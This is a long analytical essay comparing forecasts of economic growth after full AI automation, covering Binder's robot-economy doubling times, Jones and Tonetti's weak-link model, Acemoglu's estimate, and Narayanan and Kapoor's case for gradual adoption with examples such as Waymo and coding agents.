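A table in Binder's essay shows that, at today's operating hours, a tenfold rise in robot and computing costs would cut the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 and lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. This contradicts his claim that such a rise would not slow growth significantly. In replies to readers, he accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, though he expects them to fall quickly. He also doubts that chip production would be a bottleneck but says he has not investigated it in detail.

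The result is not specific to the United States. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and using coarser data. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable.

### Mines, building sites and consumers

Binder then subtracts for things that the basic calculation leaves out. Each row of the table includes the deductions in the rows above it.

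| Growth rate per year | Today's hours | Around the clock, with maintenance | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that scarcer metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Copper is among the scarcer metals, and miners have already worked through the best deposits. The ore they dig today is about 0.5 percent copper, down from 2 percent in 1900. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about as much again, from poorer ore. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment.

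Fossil fuels are a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At the costs Binder projects for 2030, running the economy on electricity instead would lower the around-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder has acknowledged that four hours of storage is too little to get through a night, so the solar figure is probably too high.

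The table allows for much less than this. Its energy row lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70, because Binder models both poorer ores and the switch from fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining needs. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would start from 0.45 or 0.50, before any deduction for construction or consumption. Binder's essay does say that such an economy would take closer to two years than one to double. That is a better headline figure for anyone who expects governments to limit emissions.

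Construction time reduces growth more in a fast-growing economy because unfinished buildings produce nothing. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the economy doubles more than twice while materials sit in a half-built factory for two years. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. The materials arrive gradually, so on average they wait about half the construction time. The table uses an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Growth would still be rapid if the wait for buildings were two years. The around-the-clock rate would then be 0.49 a year if the only other deductions were robot and computing costs.

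The largest deduction is for consumption, because steel that goes into a house cannot also go into a factory. Binder accounts for this with a standard economic model of how people trade consumption now against more of it later, which cuts growth by about half. The doubling time becomes about three years at today's operating hours, or 2.2 years with round-the-clock operation.

No one knows how much people would save. Binder suspects that competition would push saving up. If two countries start out equal, with a maximum growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. However, governments that feared unrest more than they feared their neighbours might reinvest less.

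### Production methods for an economy without workers

All these figures assume that robots do exactly what people did in 2017, in the same buildings. Binder drops that assumption in the third part of his series, and his central estimate of the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which is a doubling time of four to eight months.

He is most confident about the savings from getting rid of things only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Together with faster construction, these bring the growth rate to 0.88, a doubling time of about nine and a half months. The other gains are more speculative. AI might run the average plant more like the best ones. Building cheaper machines that wear out sooner would also make economic sense, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine designed to last 30 years would be a negligible fraction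 of the capital stock for almost all of its life.

Robots could bring faster growth by using older technology. Binder finds that the growth rate the US economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947. American firms spent decades replacing expensive workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed to make, say, a tonne of steel. If robots make labour cheap, a 1947 mill with fifty workers and little equipment may be better to copy than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of it. Binder therefore allows the model to use methods from any of five different years. He could do this for only 97 industries, since most products have changed too much to compare.

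He has not recalculated the effects of resource depletion for these methods, and some of the gains depend on engineering guesses. The four-to-eight-month range is best read as an estimate of what a well-designed robot economy might achieve before people take any of its output for themselves.

### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right proportions, and today's makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder first estimates the length of the transition with a simple model. Investors divert a share s of the existing economy's yearly output, Y, into a new automated sector. This sector also reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If K is its capital,

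dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, K reaches (sY/g)·(e^(gt) − 1) after t years. The sector's output is K/κ, where κ is the ratio of capital to yearly output. It matches the output of the old economy after

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + gκ/s)

years. About 13 percent of US output goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and κ is about 3. With g at 0.6, the automated sector catches up after about 4.5 years. If investors diverted only 0.1 percent of output, it would take about 12.5 years. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth makes the wait less than three times as long, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

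The κ of 3 describes today's whole economy, including houses and shops. A sector that grew at 0.6 a year purely by reinvesting its own output would need a κ below about 1.7. With a κ of 1.5, the sector would catch up after about three and a half years.

Binder's more realistic model tracks 71 industries and computes the fastest path from their present sizes to the ideal proportions, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy takes longest to double because the economy already produces a lot of it and power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything requires energy, Binder uses it as a proxy for the size of the economy.

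With around-the-clock operation and no construction lags, energy output doubles after 2.4 years. If people save half of all output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If they save 30 percent and the lag is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years.

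This is hard to reconcile with Forethought's tenfold gain from having AI direct human workers. If energy output takes about four years to double when robots can do every job, human workers seem unlikely to make ten times as many physical goods within a few years, unless each good takes far less energy to make.

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and more people might work in factories. His model assumes an all-knowing planner who puts every dollar in the right industry from the first day, whereas real investors would take time to notice the opportunity and would make mistakes. However, the economy may have shifted some way towards robots and chips before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.

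### Whether it would happen

*The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that the calculation assumes full automation, or at least full automation of heavy industry, and does not show that it will come. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are really forecasting that AI won't be able to do all the work. He says they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology, not economics. He expects any task that resists automation to delay the explosion but not prevent it, whereas Jones and Tonetti think such tasks could hold growth back for a long time.

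Physical output also differs from GDP. Suppose machines make a hundred times as many chairs and the price of a chair falls to a hundredth of what it was. Chair production has risen a hundredfold at the old prices, but at the new prices it contributes as much to GDP as before. Binder therefore doesn't convert his results into GDP, and he accepts that services performed by people would become expensive compared with manufactured goods. An economy could double its output of steel and electricity every year while most household spending went on nursing, teaching and live music. In the first part of the series, he says that economists' growth forecasts would be wrong by an order of magnitude, which isn't quite fair because he is comparing physical output with forecasts of GDP.

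A blunter criticism appears in a forum post sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder. The poster liked Binder's work but thought it showed that an industrial explosion was possible while showing "very little about its likelihood". This is correct as a description of the calculation, because an input-output table can be used to estimate a maximum growth rate but not how close to that rate people will choose to get.

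Binder's argument about likelihood is political. He thinks regulation would slow the robots down, but stopping them would require every country to agree. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to another state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. The temptation to build the robots would remain for as long as anyone could build them.

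This argument is persuasive for rivals the size of the United States and China, but less so for smaller countries. Binder models a closed economy with the full range of American industry, and few countries have anything close to that. A country without it that welcomed robots would still have to import many of the parts and materials to build them, and its suppliers could refuse to sell. A handful of governments might therefore be able to slow an explosion considerably, if they trusted one another enough to try.

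### Whether the estimates are too slow

Other critics think Binder, Davidson and Hadshar are too cautious. *Toward deep automation* argues that people picture rooms full of humanoid robots because specialised machinery is harder to imagine. If a device that makes a single motion costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, it does a thousand times as much work per dollar.

Replacing the robots with such devices would not help Binder's economy much. Even free labour raises the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61, since most of the capital is in buildings, heavy machinery and power stations. Specialisation would make a large difference only if it also got far more output from that equipment. One reader of Binder's series suggested doing this by making everything about five times smaller, because most industrial processes run faster at small scale. The reader's rough calculation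 for a self-copying machine shop gave a doubling time of five weeks.

A commenter on Forethought's note says that the figures for how quickly costs fall come from industries run by people, and that a superintelligent AI would presumably learn more from each doubling of production. Another commenter thinks the note is too optimistic about the fastest possible doubling, because a factory powered by solar panels has to wait for the panels to collect as much energy as went into building it.

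Binder examines this energy limit in the fourth part of his series. With today's solar technology, an all-electric economy would need more than a year and a half to recover the energy it put into its power supply. So he designs a system that can reproduce quickly, with thin plastic solar panels that robots unroll on the ground and staple down. Every component needs to last only a year. Such a system could double in ten days to a month, even allowing for the factories that make it and some transport delay.

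That limit applies only to energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could take longer to reproduce because they need more complicated supply chains. Even so, his result supports the slower end of Davidson and Hadshar's range of days or weeks. He also can't rule out nanotechnology that generates power where it uses it and reproduces in several days.

Neither estimate indicates when anyone could build such things. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions the assumption that enough brilliant AI workers could produce any futuristic technology in a couple of years, because some technologies are much harder to develop than others. Binder's solar sheets depend mainly on a type of cell that already works in the laboratory, but a nanotechnology able to make everything a modern economy needs has no working prototype. There is therefore little basis for guessing how long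 even millions of AI researchers would take to develop it.

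## The case that the hardest tasks hold growth back

In calculating growth rates, Binder assumes that machines can do every task in production. Economists who expect slower growth study what happens while machines can do most tasks but not all.

A small firm that renovates kitchens might have a designer who draws the plans, a clerk who orders the parts and a fitter who installs them, each able to deal with one kitchen a week. If AI does the designing and ordering instantly and for free, the firm still finishes one kitchen a week, because fitting is the weak link and takes as long as before. The firm's costs fall, but its output doesn't rise until the designer and the clerk learn to fit kitchens.

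Computing is a real example. Jones notes that a desktop computer gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet the owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### The weak-link formula

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the kitchen firm σ is 0, since no number of extra designs makes up for a missing fitter. If σ were between 0 and 1, extra designs would help, but only up to a point. If σ is 1 or more, doing ever more of one task is enough to raise output without limit.

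Jones and Tonetti work out what happens when AI makes some tasks unlimited. The algebra is simplest when σ is 0.5. Let A be the amount of work done on the tasks that AI takes over, and B the amount done on the rest. Output Y then satisfies

1/Y = a/A + b/B

where a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive economy, a/A makes up a fraction s of the total, where s is the share of costs that goes on the first group of tasks. As A grows without limit, a/A shrinks to nothing, so 1/Y falls by the fraction s and output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). For any σ below 1, the multiplier is

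(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Share of costs made unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinite free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what the economy pays for labour. In one case in the published version of Jones's essay, AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives the same rise with σ at 0.2.

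The formula keeps everyone else where they are, so it leaves out any gain from the designer and the clerk learning to fit kitchens.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. The studies they cite mostly put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and σ should be lower than that because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate. Their other evidence is the share of business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if σ is below 1, because the price of something abundant then falls faster than its use grows. It is much weaker evidence for 0.3 in particular, and nobody has ever observed an economy with an unlimited supply of 95 percent of its inputs. The bottom row of the table shows how much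 the exact value matters.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They use official US data on private business from 1950 to 2023, and on agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. The data don't record which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

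In their model, firms switch as soon as a machine is as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving quickly and the worker would not have. Productivity growth, meaning growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

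For private business, baseline growth is at most −0.1 percent a year, capital's share averages 0.35, and machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying capital's share by that gap and adding the baseline gives the actual growth rate of about 1.2 percent a year, essentially all of which comes from machines improving faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have kept improving at the old tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. On this account, growth depends on automating the tasks that hold production back, and making machines better at what they already do adds little.

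The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti described the use of ChatGPT as the weak link in their results and found that essentially all productivity growth would have disappeared. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributed around half of past growth to automation. The 87 percent comes from a March draft, in which Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change again.

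### Growth over the coming decades

Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future add a feedback loop. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs, so firms automate more tasks, output rises and the economy can spend more on research. Because research uses the same output as everything else, automating a task speeds up the production of both goods and ideas. Unlike the loop inside an AI company, this one runs through the whole economy, and some of the work in each round still depends on people.

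One set of simulations assumes that machines keep improving at the pace seen in private business since 1950. In the newest figures, from Jones's May 2026 slides, growth in income per person rises slowly from 2 percent a year to about 3 percent late in the century. Income is above its old trend by 4 percent in 2040, 15 percent in 2060 and 38 percent in 2080.

The fastest set assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Jones calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In this set, growth is 4.7 percent in 2020, 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. Income is 1.5 times its trend level in 2030, 3.2 times in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050. The dates are better read as 10, 20 and 30 years after machines start improving that fast, since 4.7 percent is more than twice the long-run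 American growth rate.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. If they eventually do them all, growth explodes, and in the March version of the fast case income becomes infinite around 2060. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth would head towards about 19 percent a year even at the historical pace of improvement. At the historical pace, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from a few decades of modest growth which one the economy was on.

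Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because damaging a single link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could still help someone attack the financial system.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, reached a much lower figure for the near term in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His calculation has no feedback loop and takes four steps:

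1. AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the US economy.
2. Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of the total.
3. AI would cut labour costs in those tasks by about 27 percent. Labour is a little over half of their cost, so total costs would fall by just over 14 percent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

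That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The estimate is low because its inputs are low. Weak links have little effect on it because, when cost savings are this small, the gain is roughly the share of work multiplied by the saving, whatever the value of σ.

Binder objects that such an estimate assumes AI's abilities will stay essentially at their 2023 level for ten years. This is a fair criticism of the first and third steps. The first rests on judgements of what GPT-4-generation language models could do. The third comes from experiments in which chatbots helped people write documents and answer customers. An AI agent that finishes the task by itself can save most of the labour cost instead of a quarter of it, and agents now do this for a good deal of programming. The second step is mainly a forecast of what firms will find worth paying for, and better models alone don't make that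 forecast wrong.

Updating the outdated numbers makes a large difference. If firms used AI for all of the original 20 percent of work and it cut costs by a third, productivity would rise by nearly 7 percent over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in a reply to Acemoglu that Jones and Tonetti cite, questioned some of his choices and arrived at a similar figure of 0.7 percentage points a year. Even this would be an ordinary technological boom, far short of an explosion.

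### How much computing power physical work needs

The hardest tasks to automate may be physical ones. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be hard for machines, while chess and advanced mathematics are comparatively easy for them. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this paradox to economist Pascual Restrepo's model, in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power.

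In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 computing operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21. The economy needs a billion hours of work a year. AI takes over one kind of work once there is enough computing power to do all those hours, which means 10^23 operations a year for cognitive work and 10^30 for physical work. Computing power starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by about 22 percent a year. At that rate, it takes 11.5 years to grow tenfold, which is enough to automate cognitive work, and 92 years to grow a hundred-millionfold, which is enough to automate physical work.

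The assumed growth rate of computing power is much lower than measured rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, AI would automate cognitive work after two and a half years and physical work after 20. The largest supercomputers are only part of the world's supply, and such growth would be hard to sustain for two decades, but changing this input alone moves the date by more than 70 years.

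The example also seems to get the units wrong. Bara's source gives the 10^22 figure in operations per second, but the example uses it as the total for a year, which contains about 32 million seconds. The example also errs in the other direction, because a billion hours is the work of only half a million people in a year. The table corrects the units, then replaces the half-million workers with a world workforce of about 3.5 billion.

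| Years until computing power could cover physical work | Growing 22 percent a year | Growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 92 | 20 |
| Supply converted to a yearly total | 6 | 1.3 |
| Whole world's workforce as well | 50 | 11 |

With both corrections, the world already had more than enough computing power in 2025 to do everyone's cognitive work. AI still could not do all that work, which suggests that computing power was not the main obstacle and that none of these dates is a good forecast.

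Bara's more durable result is that if machines can never do some essential physical task, the people who do it keep a fixed share of all income, half in the example. But the example sets σ at 1, so physical work doesn't hold growth back very much. Half of any growth in computing power still passes through to output, which would grow by about 10 percent a year even while people did all the physical work. Jones and Tonetti get much slower growth because they use a lower σ.

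### One task in twenty

In response to the weak-link argument, Binder says workers can move to the tasks that still need people. If people must still do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can help with it, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. He expects that by then somebody will probably have worked out how to automate the last task too.

The kitchen firm illustrates why this is correct, though incomplete. Once the designer and the clerk retrain as fitters, the firm has three fitters and finishes three kitchens a week. Extra designs are still useless without a fitter, so σ is still 0, the harshest case for growth. If only one of 20 tasks is left for people, the same reasoning gives Binder's factor of 20.

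The weak-link formula also gives a factor of 20 when σ is 0.5 and AI makes 95 percent of inputs unlimited, but for a different reason. In that calculation nobody changes jobs, and output rises because the abundant inputs partly make up for the scarce 5 percent. If workers also moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise 400-fold. Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move this way, so Binder's reply does not expose an error in it.

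His figure depends on some favourable assumptions. It requires the last task to take up a twentieth of the hours people work now. Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks includes many that machines took over long ago, and by their count people do only 19 percent of the list today. If machines did 95 percent, people's share would fall from 19 percent to 5 percent. Assuming every task takes the same amount of labour, output could then rise about fourfold.

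The freed workers also need the skills for the remaining work. Retraining a designer as a kitchen fitter may take a year or two, and retraining millions of office workers as electricians and nurses would take longer. The number of machines doing the other 19 tasks must also grow twentyfold. That is more than four doublings, which would take several years even at Binder's rates. This delay helps his argument, because engineers could use the time to work on automating the last task. His argument fails only if they need much longer to automate it than the build-out takes.

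### How soon the last tasks could go

The two sides agree that full automation would greatly raise growth and that a few remaining tasks could hold it back. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, automating everything makes growth explode. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic theory, also finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth. Cold Takes, a blog that argues AI could bring explosive growth, concedes that if AI could do 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent might plausibly slow progress dramatically. For example, AI might be able to design and run experiments but not get regulators to approve them.

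They disagree about how long the last tasks will take, and whether the past is a good guide. Jones and Tonetti list work that seems likely to need people for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a driverless car won a desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

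Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model leaves out much of what makes AI different. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because weak links are scarce and therefore, as Jones himself says, earn high returns. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own development faster than the rest of the economy. Coey suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, but he hasn't built such a model and admits that proposing extensions is far easier than making them work.

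Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects faster growth, at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest scenario. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems built for a single task gave way to ones whose learning transfers between tasks. Data that end between 2017 and 2023 would barely show the effect. He predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and estimates that Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario puts this in the 2040s or later. He argues that σ matters much less once people are no longer the weak link. Other limits would remain, such as energy, and Conversable Economist adds that AI can't create more land or natural resources.

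McCluskey thinks this disagreement about robots explains nearly all of the gap, and that putting his own dates into Jones's model would produce growth close to his own forecast. His case for those dates is the weakest part of his argument. It relies on AI's rapid progress at longer tasks, measured on work done at a computer, and on two research papers about robot dexterity. He claims the trend carries over to physical work, but he offers no comparable measurements of robots.

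## The case for gradual automation through deployment

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to a machine as soon as it is as cheap as a worker. But AT&T took decades to complete such a switch, and two pairs of researchers expect AI to take over work gradually. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that organisations change slowly however capable AI becomes. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will learn ordinary jobs over years or decades, and that most of its value will come from those jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control of the work, and think they can. Erdil and Barnett expect that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all paid work and that economic growth will speed up enormously.

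### Four steps with different limits

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" only because they think it will spread the way electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. They think it could still matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. They argue that something different limits each of the four steps described earlier (a method, a product, early adoption and adaptation), so faster progress on the first does little to shorten the last.

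A model becomes a useful product only when it works reliably with a firm's other systems. Users then have to learn what it is good for, which takes time but happens fairly predictably. Adaptation is harder to predict because it may require a new law, or many organisations changing together. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote published in the newsletter, Narayanan says that adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering.

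They expect the slowest progress where mistakes can kill people. Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises this part of their case with the example of a model that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor had spotted the problem. Hospitals that have seen such failures have good reason to start with small trials.

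### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In a steam-powered factory of that time, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power down to each machine. Machines had to stand where a shaft could reach them, and the shafts kept turning even if only one machine was in use. Factory owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit.

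The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Machines could then stand in the order that work passed between them, and the building no longer had to support heavy shafts. Firms also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers. According to the economic historian Paul David, who made the episode famous in 1990, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and about half by the early 1920s. Narayanan puts the delay at 40 years, while Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, counts about 50 years from the invention of the motor.

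Only part of this delay has an equivalent in AI. Many owners waited because their steam-powered factories still worked and new buildings were expensive, whereas a firm can try an AI agent without replacing its buildings. But engineers had to try several layouts to find the best one for an electric factory, and firms will have to experiment in the same way to learn how to organise work around agents.

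One episode is also a poor basis for a forecast. Electrification brought large gains after a long delay, but other booms followed different patterns. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison but would give equal weight to two others. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early.

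### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars are a more recent test, in which the technology itself was unfinished. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* infers from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that if AI learns from use, each round of progress has to wait until people have widely adopted the previous one. Developers of self-driving cars needed data that they could get only by driving on real roads.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the best-known driverless taxis, began as a Google project in 2009. For years its test cars carried a person who could take over. Each later extension of the taxi service needed something new.

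| Extension | Date | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides for the public in suburban Phoenix | 2020 | Detailed maps, wide and mostly dry streets, and remote staff to advise a confused car |
| San Francisco | 2023–24 | A new vehicle with better sensors for dense traffic, and permits from two state agencies |
| Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | A partnership with Uber, which takes bookings and manages the upkeep of the cars |
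| Freeways around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles | November 2025 | Almost two years of employee-only rides, at speeds where stopping is dangerous |

Waymo's safety record is good so far. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found about 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain. New problems still appear as the service grows. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin drove past stopped school buses. That month, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions.

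All this fits the gradual view, but deployment that starts slowly can speed up later. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000, across six metropolitan areas, in February 2026. Weekly rides doubled about every seven months over that period, after 15 years in which very few people could take one. The doublings can't continue indefinitely, since each new city needs cars, depots and chargers, but many of the hardest lessons carry over from one city to the next.

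### Why coding agents have not replaced engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that no level of AI ability will suddenly cause mass layoffs, even in software engineering. That field should be an easy case for rapid automation, because it has few regulatory barriers, AI agents are good at the work and engineers adopted them quickly.

They divide software engineering into three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan by writing and debugging code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, fitting it into a customer's systems and taking responsibility for it when it fails. Agents speed up the second layer, which Narayanan estimates was originally only about a third of the work. If that layer took no time and the others stayed the same, engineers would get through one and a half times as much work. Narayanan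 thinks the other two layers may be growing, as people build more software and have more of it to check.

This account is convincing on why faster coding has not made engineers ten times more productive, but less convincing as a forecast. Agents can already do some of the testing and maintenance in the third layer. A customer may insist that a person be accountable for the product, but one person could be accountable for the work of many agents. The layers will protect engineers' jobs for decades only if AI stays bad at judging what customers need, or if people refuse to let it decide.

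### An employee or a motor

Binder's comparison of AI workers with newly arrived skilled labourers challenges the electrification story. A capable enough agent could read an office's instructions, ask colleagues for help and learn where things are kept, none of which a motor could do in a factory. The firm might then not need to reorganise before it saved money.

Narayanan replies that today's agents are not dependable enough to be treated as employees. An agent that completes 70 percent of its tasks might succeed every time on the same 70 percent, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail at random on 30 percent of its attempts at any task, so someone would have to check all its work. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish between these two cases.

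Narayanan and his colleagues therefore measured whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, knew when they had failed and avoided disastrous errors. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

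This evidence is a strong argument against replacing workers with agents today, but it fits poorly with the rest of the case. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. But reliability depends partly on the model, and AI companies are working to improve it. If an agent became as consistent as a good employee, laboratory work would have removed one of the main barriers they describe.

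People took up chatbots quickly, which raises another doubt about the comparison with older technologies. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But Narayanan points out that generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. A computer also cost far more to try than a chatbot, which people can use on a device they already own.

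Using AI isn't the same as automating work. A manager who asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user, but her job hasn't been automated. The newsletter found a similar gap in medicine. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

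The newsletter's most striking example of slow adoption can support either side. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. GPT-5 then began switching to such a model automatically, and use of these models rose sharply. The obstacle had been having to choose the model from a menu, and one product update removed it. Changing how a hospital divides responsibility between a doctor and a machine will take longer, but bad product design may explain some of the delay that looks like human inertia.

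### Self-improvement and the limits of the analogy

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that the original essay barely mentioned recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that most limits on AI's effects lie outside the AI, so a system cannot overcome them by redesigning itself. In his keynote, Narayanan argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate ideas, none of which implies any of the others. A company might claim to have achieved self-improvement with a program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work. That would be very different from replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas go into AI.

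His example of an external limit is medicine, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. Trials would delay a cure for cancer, but not an AI that keeps accounts or answers customers. For most office work, the external limits are contracts, liability, old software and habit, which competitors have a strong incentive to get around. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

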